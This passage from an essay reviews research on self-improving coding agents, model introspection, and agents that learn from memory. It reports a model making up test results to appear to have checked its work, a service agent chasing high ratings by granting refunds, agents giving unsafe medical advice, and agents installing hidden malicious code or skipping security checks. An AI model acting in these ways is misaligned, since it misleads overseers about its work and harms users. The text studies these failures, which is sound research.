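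*Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026) describes a way to study how a stated value affects a series of rewrites. Each time an agent improves a program, the researchers put a short statement of a value, such as openness or conservation, into the agent's instructions. This method can show whether the value affects what the agent builds, but not whether the agent would preserve the value, because the researchers supply it each time.

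### What models can report about themselves

An agent that wants to keep its goals has to know what they are and notice when they change. But a language model's account of its own behavior can be completely wrong, as when the model made up test results and so appeared to have checked its work.

However, models do have some access to their internal states. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers added a pattern of activity associated with a concept to a model's internal processing. They told the model they might do this and asked whether it noticed anything. On some trials, models correctly said they did and named the concept. For example, Claude Opus 4.1 identified "all caps." It reported the change immediately, so it wasn't just noticing that it had started writing about an odd subject.

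A model may still invent the rest of its report. When a model called the added thought unusually intense, the question's wording may have suggested that description. Some other models also detected added concepts immediately, but less often.

A follow-up, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), uses a similar prompt, in which the researchers tell the model that half of the trials will contain an added concept. The other half are controls, which show how often a model reports a change when there was none. Suppose, for illustration, that a model reports a change in 20 percent of the trials with an added concept and in 1 percent of the controls. Its reports of a change would be right about 95 percent of the time. But when it reported no change, there would still be a 45 percent chance that the researchers had added a concept, only slightly lower than the 50 percent chance before it reported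 anything. If the traffic program were equally insensitive to changes in its goal, its programmers would learn very little from its report that nothing had changed.

These experiments slightly weaken the claim that an AI built from a neural network would have to infer everything about itself from its behavior. But detecting a briefly added concept is much easier than identifying one's own terminal goals. A model might detect the concept of speed without being able to identify whether making cars move quickly is one of its terminal goals or only a means of getting patients to a hospital.

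### Whether a false lesson stays contained

An agent can learn a mistaken lesson from a single experience and then apply it widely. Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of conversations between customers and a service agent built on the model Qwen2.5-72B. The agent behaved safely until round 60, when its performance on test questions collapsed. Shortly before, it had granted an unreasonable refund request and received a high rating. It concluded that refunds lead to high ratings and began to favor giving refunds.

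It isn't clear whether this agent had a false belief or the wrong goal. It might have wrongly believed that customers needed refunds, or it might have been trying to get high ratings, in which case its belief about refunds could have been true. An experimenter could help separate these explanations by telling the agent that nobody will rate its next answer. An agent that wanted only ratings would lose its reason to offer the refund, but an agent with the false belief would still offer it.

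In a more controlled version, the researchers wrote the memories themselves and tested seven models on 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In one case, a user who had been shot asked a medical agent for help, and the agent offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing because similar answers had succeeded in its memories. The models never gave unsafe answers without the memories, but did in an average of 71.8 percent of cases with them. That average fell to 51.4 percent when the researchers told the models to treat the memories only as references.

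Free information made the agents do worse, but this doesn't contradict Good's theorem, which applies only to agents that update their beliefs correctly and then choose the best action. An ideal agent trying to help the patient would recognize that advice that worked for an anxious person won't work for someone with a gunshot wound. The experiment shows that these agents don't meet the theorem's conditions, so more information may not improve their decisions.

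Shao and colleagues also cite work by Jan Betley and others in which training a model to write insecure code made it behave badly in unrelated areas. That result gives some reason to doubt that designers could train a false belief into a model and confine its effects to one topic. But a habit of writing insecure code is not a false belief, so the evidence is indirect.

Yudkowsky's rule against relying on false beliefs also includes a prediction that an AI will eventually discover the falsehood as it learns more. Testing this would require giving a model a specific false belief and tracking that belief as the model became more capable. The experiments on memory don't do this, so they aren't evidence for or against his prediction.

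### Checking new code before installing it

Shao and colleagues also tested agents in a situation much like the traffic program's first decision. They hid malicious code in copies of eight popular software projects, producing 371 samples, and asked agents to turn each project into a tool they could use. The agent that did best refused 7.28 percent of the samples. When the researchers told it to first assess whether each project was safe, it refused 69.0 percent. With the same instruction, another model's refusals rose from 2.70 to 68.5 percent.

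Since every sample was malicious, the higher rates could come partly from a general reluctance to accept code. An agent that refused 69 percent of all projects, safe or not, would be no better at telling safe projects from malicious ones. But if the agents did detect more of the malicious code, they could have found much of it earlier and had not looked. An agent that examines evidence only when told to can be good at evaluating it and still lack a commitment to truth.

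Agents also created security risks with tools they had written themselves. In 25 pairs of tasks, an agent could create a tool for a harmless first task and reuse it for a second task with a security risk. Across eight models, the agents handled the second task unsafely 65.5 percent of the time on average. In some cases the tool was flawed from the start, and in others the agent used a sound tool but left out a necessary check. In a separate example, an agent wrote a tool to find personal information in customer records and later used it on medical records, where it failed to remove ages and postal codes that could identify patients. Testing the tool on more customer records might never have revealed this problem. The agent also needed to check whether the medical records differed from the customer records in a way that mattered.
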